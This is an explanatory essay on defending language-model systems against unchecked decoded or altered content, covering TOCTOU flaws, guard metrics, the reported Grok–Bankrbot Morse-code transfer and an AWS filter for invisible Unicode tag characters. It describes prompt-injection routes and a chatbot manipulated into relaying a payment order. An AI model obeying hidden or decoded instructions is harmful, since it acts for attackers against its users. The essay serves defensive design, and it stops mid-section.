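# Re-checking decoded and transformed text in language-model systems

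## What is checked, what is used, and what can change in between

Systems built on large language models usually process a document before the model reads it. Software unpacks the file, extracts its text, reads any scanned pages and may translate the result. At some point in this process, a check usually decides whether the content may go on. If software converts the content after that check, or someone alters it, the model reads something that nobody checked. Security engineers have known both mistakes for decades from web servers and file systems. Language models create new opportunities for them, because a model can itself convert many formats and because many of these systems act on what they read, for example by sending emails, moving files or paying bills.

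A *gate* is a point in a language-model system where a stated policy allows, blocks or holds content or an action. Many gates are *guards*, classifiers that label text or images as safe or unsafe. A *decoder* here is any step that turns content from one form into another. Examples include text recognition in images, speech transcription, decryption, translation, a model's restatement of a request in simpler words, and the decoding of Base64, which writes arbitrary data as plain letters, digits and a few symbols. Machine-learning papers also use "decoder" in a different sense, for the part of a neural network that generates text piece by piece.

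### An attachment on its way to the calendar

Suppose a French caterer emails an office manager a quote for a staff lunch, as a PDF with a scanned second page. The manager asks an assistant to put the delivery in the office calendar. A plausible system would handle the file like this:

| Step | Content after the step | Usual check at this point |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | A PDF written out in Base64 | Spam filter |
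| The mail program decodes the attachment | A PDF file | Virus scanner; the manager looks at the page |
| A parser extracts the text | French text without its layout | None |
| Text recognition reads the scanned page | More French text, perhaps with misread characters | None |
| A translation step runs | English text | Guard on incoming content |
| The model reads the text and the manager's request | A proposed tool call with a date and an address | Guard on the model's output |
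| The calendar tool runs | A calendar entry | Permission check, sometimes a confirmation by the manager |

Things can go wrong here even though nobody means any harm. If text recognition reads the 11th as the 17th, the manager has seen the 11th but the calendar receives the 17th. The guard will not catch the error, since both dates are safe.

The parser deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) explain that drawing a PDF page and extracting its text are independent processes, and that the PDF standard does not require their results to agree. This arrangement is older than language models and exists for good reasons, including search, copying and accessibility. Rule-based libraries extract text by following the file's internal structure. Other tools draw the page first and run text recognition on the image, and some newer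 products made for language models add further processing to a rule-based library.

Liu and Ming collected 25 ways in which the extracted text can differ from the visible page and tried them on seven commercial services. Every service was exposed to at least 12 of them, and the worst to 21. The software that prepared the document mattered more than the model that read it. One web service seemed to use the rendered page for short PDFs and text extraction for longer ones, so the length of a file can change what the model receives. The planted text consisted of false statements, not commands, so the experiment shows that a model can read a different document from its user but doesn't test whether it would obey planted commands.

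The worse problem is a model obeying the text it reads. *Prompt injection* is text, within material a model reads, that makes the model follow the text's author instead of its user. The caterer, or anyone else who had handled the caterer's file, could have put an instruction in it that leads to an email the manager never asked for.

Most production systems handle this with guards in two places. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the common layout, with one filter on the model's input and another on its output, each needing its own pass through a guard model. Controls before generation make the model less likely to propose something unsafe, while controls after generation keep an unsafe proposal from becoming an action, and *AgentSecBench* (2026) recommends that real systems use both. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) draws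 a distinction at a later stage, between what an attacker can persuade a model to say or decide and what happens when the decision reaches the operating system. An attacker gains nothing from an injection if the software that runs the tool blocks the action regardless of what the model decided.

### The rule in symbols

Suppose a decoder T transforms incoming content x, and the model or a tool, U, uses the result. The gate G must then check T(x) in the form U uses, at the moment U uses it.

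In the caterer's case, T is a chain of four decoders: Base64 decoding, parsing, text recognition and translation. The virus scanner runs after the Base64 step, so its verdict covers the PDF file but not the English text, which did not exist yet. The rule places the guard after the last decoder, directly before the model. It also requires another gate between the model and the calendar, because the model's output is a new transformation of everything the model read.

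A verdict from G applies to whatever G received. It carries over to the use only if U consumes exactly that, and there are two basic ways for it to consume something else:

- G judged x, but U consumes T(x). The content has changed form since the check, even if nobody touched it.
- G judged x, but x has since become x′. The form is the same and the content is different.

In one system, text can be both edited and transformed between the check and its use. For example, a guard might check a raw file on Monday, and the model might receive a translation of the version edited on Tuesday.

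Language models complicate the rule because some decoders do not give the same result twice. A model asked to restate a request, for example, may word it differently on a second run. The guard and the model must therefore receive the same copy of the restated request, not outputs from separate runs.

The other complication is that U may contain its own decoder. A model that can read Base64 doesn't need the text decoded beforehand, and a gate outside the model can't inspect the decoding that happens inside. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting failure the *decode gap*, in which a guard passes an encoded request that it would block in plain language. In the paper's own defence, a model decodes the request and the guard checks the decoded text. If the guard passes it, the target model answers the original input, so G judges T(x) while U consumes x. This is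 reasonable if the decoded text matches what the target model will make of the original, but the defence can fail where the two differ.

### Checking too early

The mistake of judging x and using T(x) is listed as *CWE-180* in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws kept by the non-profit MITRE. The entry describes a program that validates input before reducing it to *canonical form*, the single agreed form to which all equivalent inputs reduce. In the example, a program may open files only in one safe folder. It checks that the requested path begins with the folder's name, and then converts the path to canonical form. A path that begins with the safe folder and continues with two dots, which mean "one level up", can pass the check even though its canonical form points outside the folder. The fix is to convert the path first and then check the result.

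Text has the same problem as file paths. The letter é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU SEI) tells Java programmers to normalise untrusted strings before validating them because one string can have many representations in Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters. MITRE also warns that a program should not decode the same input twice, since the extra decoding can produce something dangerous after the check.

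Translation and text recognition fit this definition less well. Two translators will put the caterer's French into different English, and neither version is the agreed form of the original. MITRE's parent entry, Early Validation (CWE-179), comes closer because it covers dangerous inputs that arise only after a modification. However, the modifications it covers are mainly protective ones, such as cleaning and canonicalising. Applying the entry to a translation step stretches it somewhat, though the ordering error is the same.

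A person can also check too early. A user may look over an image at full size before the system shrinks it for the model, and the shrinking can reveal text that was invisible in the original. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on Google's Gemini command-line tool and several other products.

### Races

The case in which x becomes x′ is a race, and its classic setting is the Unix file system. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traces descriptions of it back to two research projects of the 1970s. The paper's standard example is a program running with administrator rights that has to save data in an ordinary user's file. The program first checks that the user may write to the file with that name, then opens the file by name and writes to it. Between the check and the opening, an attacker deletes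 the file and replaces it with a link of the same name to the system's password file. The program then writes to the password file with full rights, although the check was made on the user's original file.

Bishop and Dilger trace the fault to the use of names. Unix looks up a path name afresh each time a program uses it, so the same name can lead to different files a moment apart. A file descriptor, the handle a program gets when it opens a file, stays bound to that file. The flaw is exploitable only if a later operation relies on an earlier one and an attacker can change what the name refers to, or the object itself, in the interval between them. The same code is harmless in a folder that the attacker cannot alter. Their tool for finding such intervals flagged 24 in the mail program sendmail.

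The distinction between names and objects also applies to the caterer's quote. If the quote is sent as an attachment, the copy in the manager's mailbox doesn't change. A link to a shared folder is a name, so the caterer can edit the document after the guard has fetched and approved it, and the model can then fetch a different version from the same address. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this problem in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

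MITRE's *CWE-367* defines the flaw as checking the state of a resource before using it, when that state can change in between in a way that invalidates the check. The flaw is usually called TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use", and a *TOCTOU gap* is the interval in which the thing checked can change. One of MITRE's examples shows that converting to canonical form before checking does not always prevent the flaw. The program resolves a link to the real file and then checks the owner, which is the order that CWE-180 recommends, but an attacker can still swap the file for a link after the check.

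The flaw remains common. In mid-2026, the *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* page of the GCVE vulnerability database listed 1,408 such vulnerabilities. MITRE says that people seldom report cases that do not involve file links, but that these cases are likely in code that tries to be secure.

Checking again does not by itself remove the gap, because there is also an interval between the repeated check and the use. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) argues this for autonomous systems, pointing out that the classical file-system remedies worked by removing the gap, which re-evaluation alone cannot do. This is why the rule includes the words "at the moment U consumes it". Experiments are needed to determine how far agents can meet that requirement in practice.

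### Why one name covers both

People often call the early check a TOCTOU flaw too, although no race takes place, and the term's history partly explains why. Bishop and Dilger first define the flaw broadly, as a program checking an object for some characteristic and then taking an action that assumes the characteristic still holds when it does not. A guard that finds no harmful request in a Base64 string, followed by a model that acts on the decoded text, fits that definition fairly well. The idea of a race comes in only with their remark that exploitation requires an attacker to act between the check and the action.

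Unlike a race, an early check fails even if the sender does nothing after pressing "send", because the system's own decoder changes the content. A race occurs only if somebody, or some other process, alters the content between the check and the use.

The loose usage also covers cases that are neither. Rashidi discusses a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project. The flaw worked even if the project never changed, because the code could run before the check had finished. Rashidi nonetheless describes it as having exactly the shape of a TOCTOU race.

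The broad sense might help researchers find related work under a common name. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers found that work on TOCTOU races and work on attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, form separate literatures, although both concern state that a system validated and then relied on. The narrow sense is more useful for someone repairing a system, because the repairs differ. Locking a file keeps it from changing after the check, but it doesn't help if the guard checks Base64 text and the model reads the decoded English. Moving the guard after the decoder addresses that problem, but the document can still change after the guard checks it.

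### Zero trust, and the model as a user

The security principle people most often apply to these problems is *zero trust*. John Kindervag coined the term at the research firm Forrester, building on the older idea that a system should not trust a request just because it comes from inside the company's network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard account. Under zero trust, a system never grants trust implicitly and must evaluate it continually. Each request for a resource goes through a decision point, which applies the policy, and an enforcement point, which opens or closes the connection. A request receives only the privileges its task needs.

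Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to an airport, where everyone passes through one security checkpoint and is then trusted in the boarding area. The checkpoint cannot apply further policy to anyone who has passed it, so they want the trusted area to be as small as possible and the checkpoint close to what it protects. In the attachment pipeline, a decoder that runs after the guard produces new content inside the trusted area.

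The NIST document is mainly about who is asking, from which device, and with what rights. Even if the caterer's identity is confirmed, the file they send may contain somebody else's text. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, applies the principle to what a model writes. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* notes that whoever controls the prompt can influence the output, so passing that output straight to other software resembles giving users indirect access to functions they should not reach. Its first recommendation is to "treat the model as any other user", adopting a zero-trust approach and validating what goes from the model to backend functions. If the assistant writes a database query, the database should handle it as cautiously as a query typed by a stranger.

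This is good advice, but it leaves most of the design open, including which gate to use. For output with a formal grammar, OWASP can name specific protections, such as parameterised queries, which keep data separate from database commands. Ready-made tools cover only some cases. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) found that, apart from one for database queries, the checks in the software package Guardrails AI did not directly apply to most of its attack scenarios. Free prose is even harder to check. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), which concerns apps that exchange text through a chatbot, argues that validating such text means judging its meaning, and that only another language model can do that. On this view, the gate does not deserve full trust either, because the model behind it is fallible in the same ways.

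The principle also does not specify how often to check. Rose and colleagues accept that a system may have evaluated trust only "sometime recently" and not directly before the transaction, which leaves room for a TOCTOU gap. They leave the timing of renewed authorisation to a policy that balances security, availability, usability and cost. They exclude anonymous public services from their tenets because an organisation cannot impose internal policies on outsiders. A chatbot open to everyone is such a service. A later NIST guide describes 19 example implementations, built with 24 collaborators, so the principle permits many designs. How much computing each additional gate uses, and how much harmless work it refuses, has to be measured.

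### Measuring a gate

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that get past the defence. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that a system blocks or refuses. Both are needed to judge a defence, since one that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but also blocks every harmless request.

In an invented test, a model receives 100 harmful requests in encoded form and 200 harmless ones. Without a guard, it answers 60 of the harmful requests and refuses 4 of the harmless ones, so the attack success rate is 60% and over-refusal is 2%. With a guard added, 50 of the harmful requests are blocked, but the model would have refused 20 of those anyway, so 30 attacks still succeed and the attack success rate is 30%. The guard also blocks 20 harmless requests that the model would have answered, which raises over-refusal to 24 in 200, or 12%.

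Whether halving successful attacks justifies ten points of over-refusal depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If 100 of 100,000 daily requests are harmful and the same rates hold, the guard prevents 30 successful attacks a day and refuses 9,990 additional harmless requests, or 333 for each attack prevented. The tradeoff is worse when an attacker can try several encodings, which is why some studies report a best-of-suite rate that counts a target as broken if any attack in a set succeeds.

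A block rate alone can mislead, because a guard that blocks no attacks may have misclassified them or may never have received them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separates these cases for two guards that accept only text. The test software dropped the images before calling the guards, so their failure to block attacks hidden in pictures does not show how well they classify attacks. These guards lacked a *view*, which is a form of the content that a guard could be given to read. Running text recognition on the images first would supply that view.

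Even a block rate well above zero may not show that a guard decoded the text it blocked. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested WildGuard, a widely used guard, on harmful requests disguised with combining marks, the Unicode characters that add accents to letters. WildGuard blocked 25 of every 100 of these requests, but it also blocked 44 of every 100 harmless texts with the same marks and 45 of every 100 harmless texts without them. The paper therefore counts a result only if a guard blocks encoded attacks more often than harmless text encoded the same way. By that standard, WildGuard's 25 blocks per 100 are no evidence that it had decoded anything.

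## Grok and Bankrbot: a decoded message taken for a payment order

On 4 May 2026, a payment bot on the social network X sent about 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB to a stranger's address. The tokens came from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people's posts on X. By most accounts, someone posted the order in Morse code, Grok translated it in a public reply, and the bot carried it out. The bot received the order already decoded into plain English, and its mistake was about who had given the order.

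### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences to its bot, Bankrbot, including in public posts. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) describes how Grok's account became involved. On 7 March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DRB, for DebtReliefBot, and the user launched it through Bankr. Within three days DRB had a market value of $38 million. Grok's account counted as the token's creator, so a share of the trading fees went into its Bankr wallet.

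Later on the day of the launch, a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH of those fees (ETH is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain). Bankr's co-founder, who goes by Deployer or 0xDeployer, announced that "Bankr will no longer be responding to Grok". According to a quote in ForkLog, the reason was that Grok was not designed to manage a wallet responsibly. People had launched more than 16 other tokens from Grok's suggestions, and after the block they could no longer do so. Fees from DRB kept arriving. By the time Peaster wrote, the wallet had received at least another $600,000, and nobody knew what X would do with the money.

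### The transfer of 4 May 2026

The transfer itself is well established. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* identifies it in the public record of Base, the blockchain on which it took place. The events before it are less certain, because someone deleted the original post and the attacker's X account disappeared within minutes. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the sequence from other posts, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* qualifies most of the steps with "reportedly" or "allegedly". The reported order is this:

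1. Grok's wallet acquired a Bankr Club membership, a digital token that widened what the wallet could do on Bankr. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker sent it as a gift. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had found it in the wallet beforehand.
2. The attacker published a post containing Morse code.
3. Grok replied in public with the English text, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send the tokens.
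4. Bankrbot took the reply as a command from the wallet's holder and made the transfer.

The accounts differ on what the attacker asked for. According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot. In CryptoSlate's account, Grok only decoded the text, which included the tag. Grok would have found it harder to detect an attempt to reach a payment system in the second case, because the attacker appeared to be asking only for a translation.

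CryptoSlate puts the value of the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000. The security firm SlowMist puts it at $174,570, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. The recipient sold the tokens almost at once. Deployer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. SlowMist describes the rest as an unofficial bug bounty. A group called the DRB Task Force rejects that description. It told BeInCrypto that the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. If so, the recovery depended on the attacker's carelessness, which a security control should not rely on.

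Bankr and SlowMist also disagree about who held the wallet's keys. Bankr says that it holds no keys and that whoever controls an X account controls that account's wallet. SlowMist calls the wallet custodial, which would mean that Bankr did hold the keys. Under either description, a post from Grok's X account was enough to move the money, so the attacker only had to influence what the account posted and didn't need to log in to it.

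### The block that disappeared

Deployer said publicly that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a hard-coded block on Grok's replies, meant to stop one language model from passing an injection to another. Bankr then rewrote the agent and didn't carry the block over. Cequence, a security vendor, says instead that the block was still in place and the gifted membership made it possible to bypass. The first account is more likely, because Deployer is better placed to know what was in the code and had little to gain by admitting to a forgotten safeguard.

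A hard-coded exception is easy to lose in a rewrite. The line of code made the bot ignore Grok's account but didn't record the reason, which was that Grok's replies can contain strangers' instructions. Programmers who rewrite a system mostly work from a list of what it should do. If the new version answers an account that the old one ignored, it can still do everything on the list and pass every test of the product's features. A test that replayed the March 2025 theft would have failed on the new version and revealed the missing exception. Belkin similarly argues in *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets* that a company should track a control added after an incident as a requirement and not leave it as an implementation detail.

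The exception was also too narrow. Bankr gives a wallet to any X account that interacts with it, so another chatbot that answers strangers would create the same problem. Bankr added a stronger block after the incident, but Deployer describes it as again applying to Grok's account.

Deployer also pointed to controls that account owners can set themselves. They can restrict an API key, the credential a program uses to give Bankr orders, to certain internet addresses or permissions, and they can stop Bankr from executing commands in X replies. BeInCrypto reports that these controls were newly rolled out, while CryptoSlate reports that they were already available. An older copy of Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* lists read-only keys, which supports CryptoSlate's account of that control. Disabling commands from X replies would have prevented the transfer, but somebody would have had to change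 the setting, and Bankr's founder said that the wallet had no administrator at xAI.

### Decoded text keeps its author's authority

The exception took the place of a general rule, called a *role gate*, which uses a text's origin to determine whether a system may treat it as instructions or only as data. For a decoder, this means that the decoded text has the same authority as whoever supplied the encoded text, and passing it through a model never raises that authority.

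Write a(x) for the set of things that the supplier of x may order. For a decoder T, the role gate requires

a(T(x)) ⊆ a(x).

A system may act on an order in decoded text only if whoever supplied the original text was allowed to give that order. A model's reply usually draws on several inputs. In that case, under the cautious version of the rule, the system may act on an order in the reply only if the supplier of every input was allowed to give it.

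Anyone on X, including the attacker, may ask Grok for a translation. The attacker had no right to spend from Grok's wallet, so the translation did not authorize a payment. Bankrbot, however, judged authority by the account that published the post. Because Grok's account published the reply, Bankrbot treated it as an order from the wallet's holder.

The translation may well have been perfect, but its quality is irrelevant here. A bank interpreter who correctly translates a customer's request for a transfer has not ordered a transfer from the interpreter's own account.

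The cautious version of the rule also explains why the old block was right. On X, Grok mostly answers strangers, so their text shapes nearly everything it posts, and none of them is allowed to spend from its wallet. Bankrbot should therefore accept no payment orders from Grok's replies. The same reasoning applies to every other public chatbot, so no one has to keep a list of them.

### The confused deputy

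In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to write debugging information. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify that its own permission was for writing the statistics and the user's was for writing the debugging information.

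Grok was in the compiler's position, doing a job for a user from an account that had spending rights at Bankr. It was an unusual deputy, though, because Bankr had attached the wallet to the account automatically. SlowMist stresses that Grok held no private keys and did not carry out the transaction. It identifies the root cause as Bankr converting Grok's output directly into transfer commands without enough verification of identity or intent. That seems right as a guide to who should fix the problem, since xAI can't keep track of every service that treats Grok's posts as orders.

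Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, which combines the name of a thing with the right to use it. A user who wants the compiler to write to a file passes it a capability for that file, and the compiler uses only that capability to write. The user in the story could type the name of the billing file but had no capability for that file to pass to the compiler. A payment bot could likewise accept an order only if it arrives with a right to spend from the wallet. The attacker could make Grok publish almost any sentence, but would have had no such right to include in the post.

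### Why message roles did not settle it

Developers of language models already have a scheme for ranking instructions. A conversation reaches the model as a series of messages, each with a role. A *system* message comes from whoever runs the platform, a *developer* message from the company that built the application, and a *user* message from the person typing. A *tool* message contains what a tool returned, such as the text of a web page.

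OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should treat these messages in the Model Spec, its public description of intended model behaviour. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, points to the December 2025 edition and lists the levels of authority as root, system, developer and user. Tool messages have no authority of their own, so the model should treat a command on a web page only as information about the page. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the model should follow the higher level when instructions conflict. Users and developers cannot override the hard safety rules at the top level, but many defaults can be overridden. For example, a user's request that the model make fun of them generally outranks the default policy against abuse.

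Other companies use similar rankings. Within one conversation, such a ranking works as a role gate, but the gate is partly learned behavior. OpenAI trains models on tasks with conflicting instructions and finds that this makes them more robust to injections in tool outputs, though some attacks still succeed.

Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly could have paid the attacker. In Grok's conversation, the Morse post was presumably a user message, and Grok's translation was the model's answer. When that answer appeared on X, it carried an account name but no role label. Bankrbot then began a new conversation, in which ordinary code had to assign the text a role before the model read it. If the code goes by the account name, the text becomes a user message from the wallet's holder, and a model that follows the ranking should carry it out. If the code enters the same text as a tool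 message, the same model should treat it as information.

A *provenance label* would prevent this loss inside a single system. The label stays attached to a piece of content and records where it came from and what it may be used for. The research design CaMeL tracks such labels in software. But two companies that communicate through public posts have no shared place to put one. Bankrbot could probably still have seen that Grok was answering a stranger, since X displays which post each reply answers.

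### Five gates, tried on the same transfer

We can't calculate an attack success rate from one incident, so we can only reason about which controls would have changed the outcome. The third column below covers a hypothetical case in which a guard classified the decoded text as harmless conversation but Bankrbot still treated it as an order.

| Gate | Would it have stopped the transfer? | And if the text had looked harmless? | Cost to legitimate users |
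|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the decoded reply | Only if the guard looked for payment commands | No | Some innocent replies that mention the bot disappear |
| Refusing commands written by a model | Yes | Yes | Nobody can trade through a chatbot |
| Recipient allow-list | Yes, if switched on | Yes | Payments to new recipients have to wait |
| Spending limit | Yes, at $500 | Yes, except for small sums | Large payments need a change of settings |
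| Human confirmation | Yes, if a person receives the request | Yes, if the person sees the amount and recipient | An extra step for each payment |

Screening decoded text is the weakest of these defenses, even though it is the obvious response to an attack in Morse code. A guard that looks for harmful content has little reason to flag a request to send tokens, because a wallet's rightful owner would write the same sentence and Bankr is designed to act on it. CryptoSlate suggests a narrower screen that removes text resembling a tool command from Grok's replies. This would probably have caught the reply as reported. However, xAI would need to know what every service on X accepts as a command, and Bankrbot's commands have no fixed form to search for because it accepts ordinary language.

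The case for refusing commands written by a model is stronger because the refusal works however the command is worded. According to Deployer, the version of the agent before the rewrite would have ignored the reply. But Bankr must know which accounts belong to models. It knew about Grok, but many accounts on X don't disclose that a model writes their posts.

Bankr's undated help page *Protecting Your Account* describes both the allow-list and the spending limit. The allow-list, which restricts payments to permitted recipients, is off by default. When an owner turns it on, a newly added recipient has to wait, by default for 24 hours. Bankr's developer documentation says that changing these settings requires logging in on the web, so a sentence in a post can't add the attacker to the list. But again, nobody was there to turn the list on for Grok's wallet.

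The spending limit is on by default, at $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. By SlowMist's valuation, the transfer was about 350 times the limit. An attacker who stayed within it would have needed almost a year to take the same sum, and someone could have noticed at any time. Bankr's software applies the limit where transactions go out to the blockchain, so it covers orders from chat, programs and the command line alike. If the software can't find a price for a token, it rejects the transaction, which closes a loophole for obscure coins. This default should have blocked the transfer on 4 May, so Bankr probably introduced it later or had not applied it to Grok's wallet, though the documentation doesn't present the limit as a response to the incident.

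Human confirmation seems the safest of the five, provided that a person gives it. If Bankrbot had asked on X whether to send the tokens, Grok would have answered, and the attacker could have tried to influence that answer too. The request must reach a person through a separate login and show the transfer that the software will make, not the conversation that led to it. The approval must also stay tied to that exact transfer, a problem that recurs with Cursor's tool settings and payment mandates.

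Another check belongs at the start of the sequence. SlowMist criticises Bankr for granting high-risk permissions as soon as a membership became active. If the attacker did send the membership as a gift, a stranger was able to expand a wallet's permissions by sending something to it. Bankr could require the holder to accept the new permissions first, which would take one click. The gift would then have changed nothing for a wallet without an active holder.

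The best combination of safeguards for such a wallet is probably refusing commands written by a model, which deals with the cause, and setting a default spending limit. The limit works without anyone watching, and it still holds if a programmer deletes the refusal by mistake.

### When one agent has to act on another's message

A strict role gate, under which a model's message can never give an order, seems to forbid much of what people want from agents. A purchasing agent, for example, may need to order stock when a warehouse agent reports that stock is running low. Bankr's users relied on a similar arrangement for a less serious purpose in March 2025, when they launched tokens from names that Grok suggested.

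An agent can act on another agent's payment order under explicit delegation, where the owner of the money decides in advance which agent may order what, up to which amount and until when. A shop owner might let the warehouse agent order up to $200 of goods a week from two named suppliers. The agent's message then only triggers a payment the owner has already authorized. The Model Spec also allows this, since quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default, but an instruction that has authority can grant them some. Someone could still deceive the warehouse agent, but the damage would be limited to $200 a week of unwanted goods from a known supplier.

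Nobody had given such permission for Grok. Bankr created the wallet automatically and treated control of the X account as control of the money, so any public reply from the account could be taken as a payment order.

A harder objection applies to the cautious version of the rule, under which a reply may order only what all its inputs could have ordered. The office assistant could then never put the caterer's delivery in the calendar, because the caterer has no right to write there. The solution is to let untrusted text supply the details of an action without choosing the action itself. The manager chose the action by asking for a calendar entry, and the caterer's quote supplies only the date and address.

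This is not enough for payments, because the blanks are the recipient and the amount, which are all a thief needs to control. A delegation to spend money therefore has to itself set both, either exactly or through an allow-list of recipients and a limit on the amount, and the message must not be able to change them.

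## Amazon's filter for invisible characters: cleaning text until nothing changes

An email can contain text that a language model can read but a person can't see. One way to hide text like this is to write it in *tag characters*, 97 Unicode characters that screens normally leave blank. Nearly all of them correspond to the letters, digits and punctuation marks of ASCII, the basic English character set. The Unicode Consortium originally meant them for labelling the language of a text. It later dropped that use as complicated and unnecessary, and now intends them only for certain flag emoji.

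Each tag letter's number is the ordinary letter's number plus a fixed amount. Programs that display text have no image for a tag letter, so they show nothing. A model receives characters as numbers, usually after other software has split the rare ones into bytes. The bytes of tag letters follow alphabetical order, as those of ordinary letters do, and a model can learn that pattern. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a post on the security blog of Amazon's cloud business, warns that models can read tag characters and act on them. In its example, a user asks an email assistant for a summary, and the assistant also follows a hidden instruction to delete the inbox.

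The role gate that Bankrbot lacked would give that order no authority, whether or not the order was hidden. But role gates inside a model are partly learned and sometimes fail, so it also makes sense to remove the hidden text before the model reads it.

### How one pass creates a hidden character

Removing 97 known characters is easy in most programming languages. It is harder in Java, which stores text in 16-bit units. Each unit has only 65,536 possible values, while Unicode has room for more than a million characters, so Java writes each character beyond the first 65,536 as two units, a high half followed by a low half. Unicode calls these halves *surrogates* and reserves a range of values for them, and a surrogate on its own is not a character.

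AWS starts with a filter that people often recommend online. It goes through the text once, drops every tag character except the one that ends a flag sequence, and keeps everything else, including unpaired halves. In the table below, H is the high half of a tag character and L is the low half.

| Stage | Units in memory | How Java reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Input | H H L L | A stray half, a tag character, a stray half |
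| After one pass | H L | A tag character |
| After a second pass | None | Empty text |

The filter correctly removes the pair in the middle. This leaves the two stray halves next to each other, and Java reads them as a new tag character, which then reaches the model. This is a small example of checking too early, because the filter checked each half separately before its own deletion joined them.

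### Why the corrected loop stops

AWS's corrected version works like this:

1. Save a copy of the text.
2. Go through the text and drop every tag character and every stray half.
3. Compare the result with the copy. If they differ, start again with the result. If they are the same, return it.

The loop must end because a pass can only delete text. Each pass that changes the text shortens it by at least one unit. A text of n units can therefore shrink at most n times, so the loop stops after at most n + 1 passes.

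In practice it never needs more than two. After the first pass, the text contains no stray halves, only complete characters that the filter has decided to keep. Placing two complete characters side by side cannot produce a third, because each high half already has its own low half. The second pass therefore finds nothing to delete and only confirms the first. If f is one pass of the filter, then

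f(f(x)) = f(x)

for every text x. Mathematicians call such an operation *idempotent*.

AWS's correction repeats the filter until the text stops changing and also deletes stray halves. Either repair alone would have fixed the example. A loop that deletes only tag characters works too, but it may need many passes. Three high halves followed by three low halves, for example, take three passes to clear and a fourth to confirm that nothing changes. AWS's claim that Java applications remain vulnerable without a recursive function is too strong, because a single pass that also deletes stray halves is enough. The loop is still worth keeping. It adds one pass over the text, but it protects the filter if a programmer later adds a rule that deletes longer sequences and so joins other fragments.

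Python strings hold whole characters, so two halves that become neighbours stay separate and AWS's Python version has no loop. It removes stray halves anyway, because many models can put adjacent halves back together themselves. (As printed, the Python sample won't run, because one of its comments uses Java's comment marks.)

Messages that differ only in their tag characters reduce to the same cleaned text, which makes that text a canonical form with respect to those characters. The guard has to check the cleaned text, and the model has to receive that same text. The filter should also run after the other decoders. If it runs on an email while an attachment is still in Base64, it can't find tag characters inside the attachment, and they appear when the mail program decodes it.

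### Flags and rare characters

The emoji for the flag of England is a sequence of seven characters: a black flag, five tag letters that spell a code for England, and a tag that marks the end. Scotland and Wales have similar sequences. The filter removes the tags, so all three flags become the same black flag. AWS considers this unimportant for most businesses, which is probably right for a bank. But an assistant that sorts comments on a match between England and Scotland would no longer be able to tell which side some people support, because the flag was the only sign.

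A more careful filter could keep those three sequences and delete every other tag character. It would need an exact list, because a filter that kept any tags following a black flag could let hidden text through again. According to Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence*, the code of any state or province in an international standard also makes a valid flag sequence, and WhatsApp has used one for Texas.

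The Java sample can also delete valid characters, a drawback AWS doesn't list. To find stray halves, it uses a Java function that accepts only a 16-bit value, so it first converts each character's full number to 16 bits. Under Oracle's *Java Language Specification Third Edition*, this conversion keeps only the lowest 16 bits. The rare Chinese character U+2D800 (Unicode numbers are written in base 16) therefore loses its leading 2 and becomes D800, the first value reserved for halves, so the filter deletes it as a stray half.

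The same happens to all 2,048 characters from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. They make up more than a quarter of a 7,473-character Unicode block for rare and historic Chinese characters and some used to write Zhuang, a language of southern China. The filter also deletes characters from Sutton SignWriting, a notation for sign languages whose Unicode block begins at U+1D800. It leaves everyday Chinese characters intact because each fits in one unit, and ordinary emoji because their lowest bits fall outside the reserved range.

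Few people will type one of the deleted characters, but those who do may be writing a personal name or quoting an old text, and the filter doesn't mark the deletion. The fix is to compare the full number with the reserved range before converting it, as AWS's Python sample does. SEI has a general rule against this kind of mistake, which requires Java programmers to check that a value fits before converting it to a narrower type.

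### Decoding has no natural end

Repeated cleaning works because each pass only deletes characters, and those characters have almost no legitimate use. Decoding text until nothing changes and then checking the result fails, as the examples of two common encodings show.
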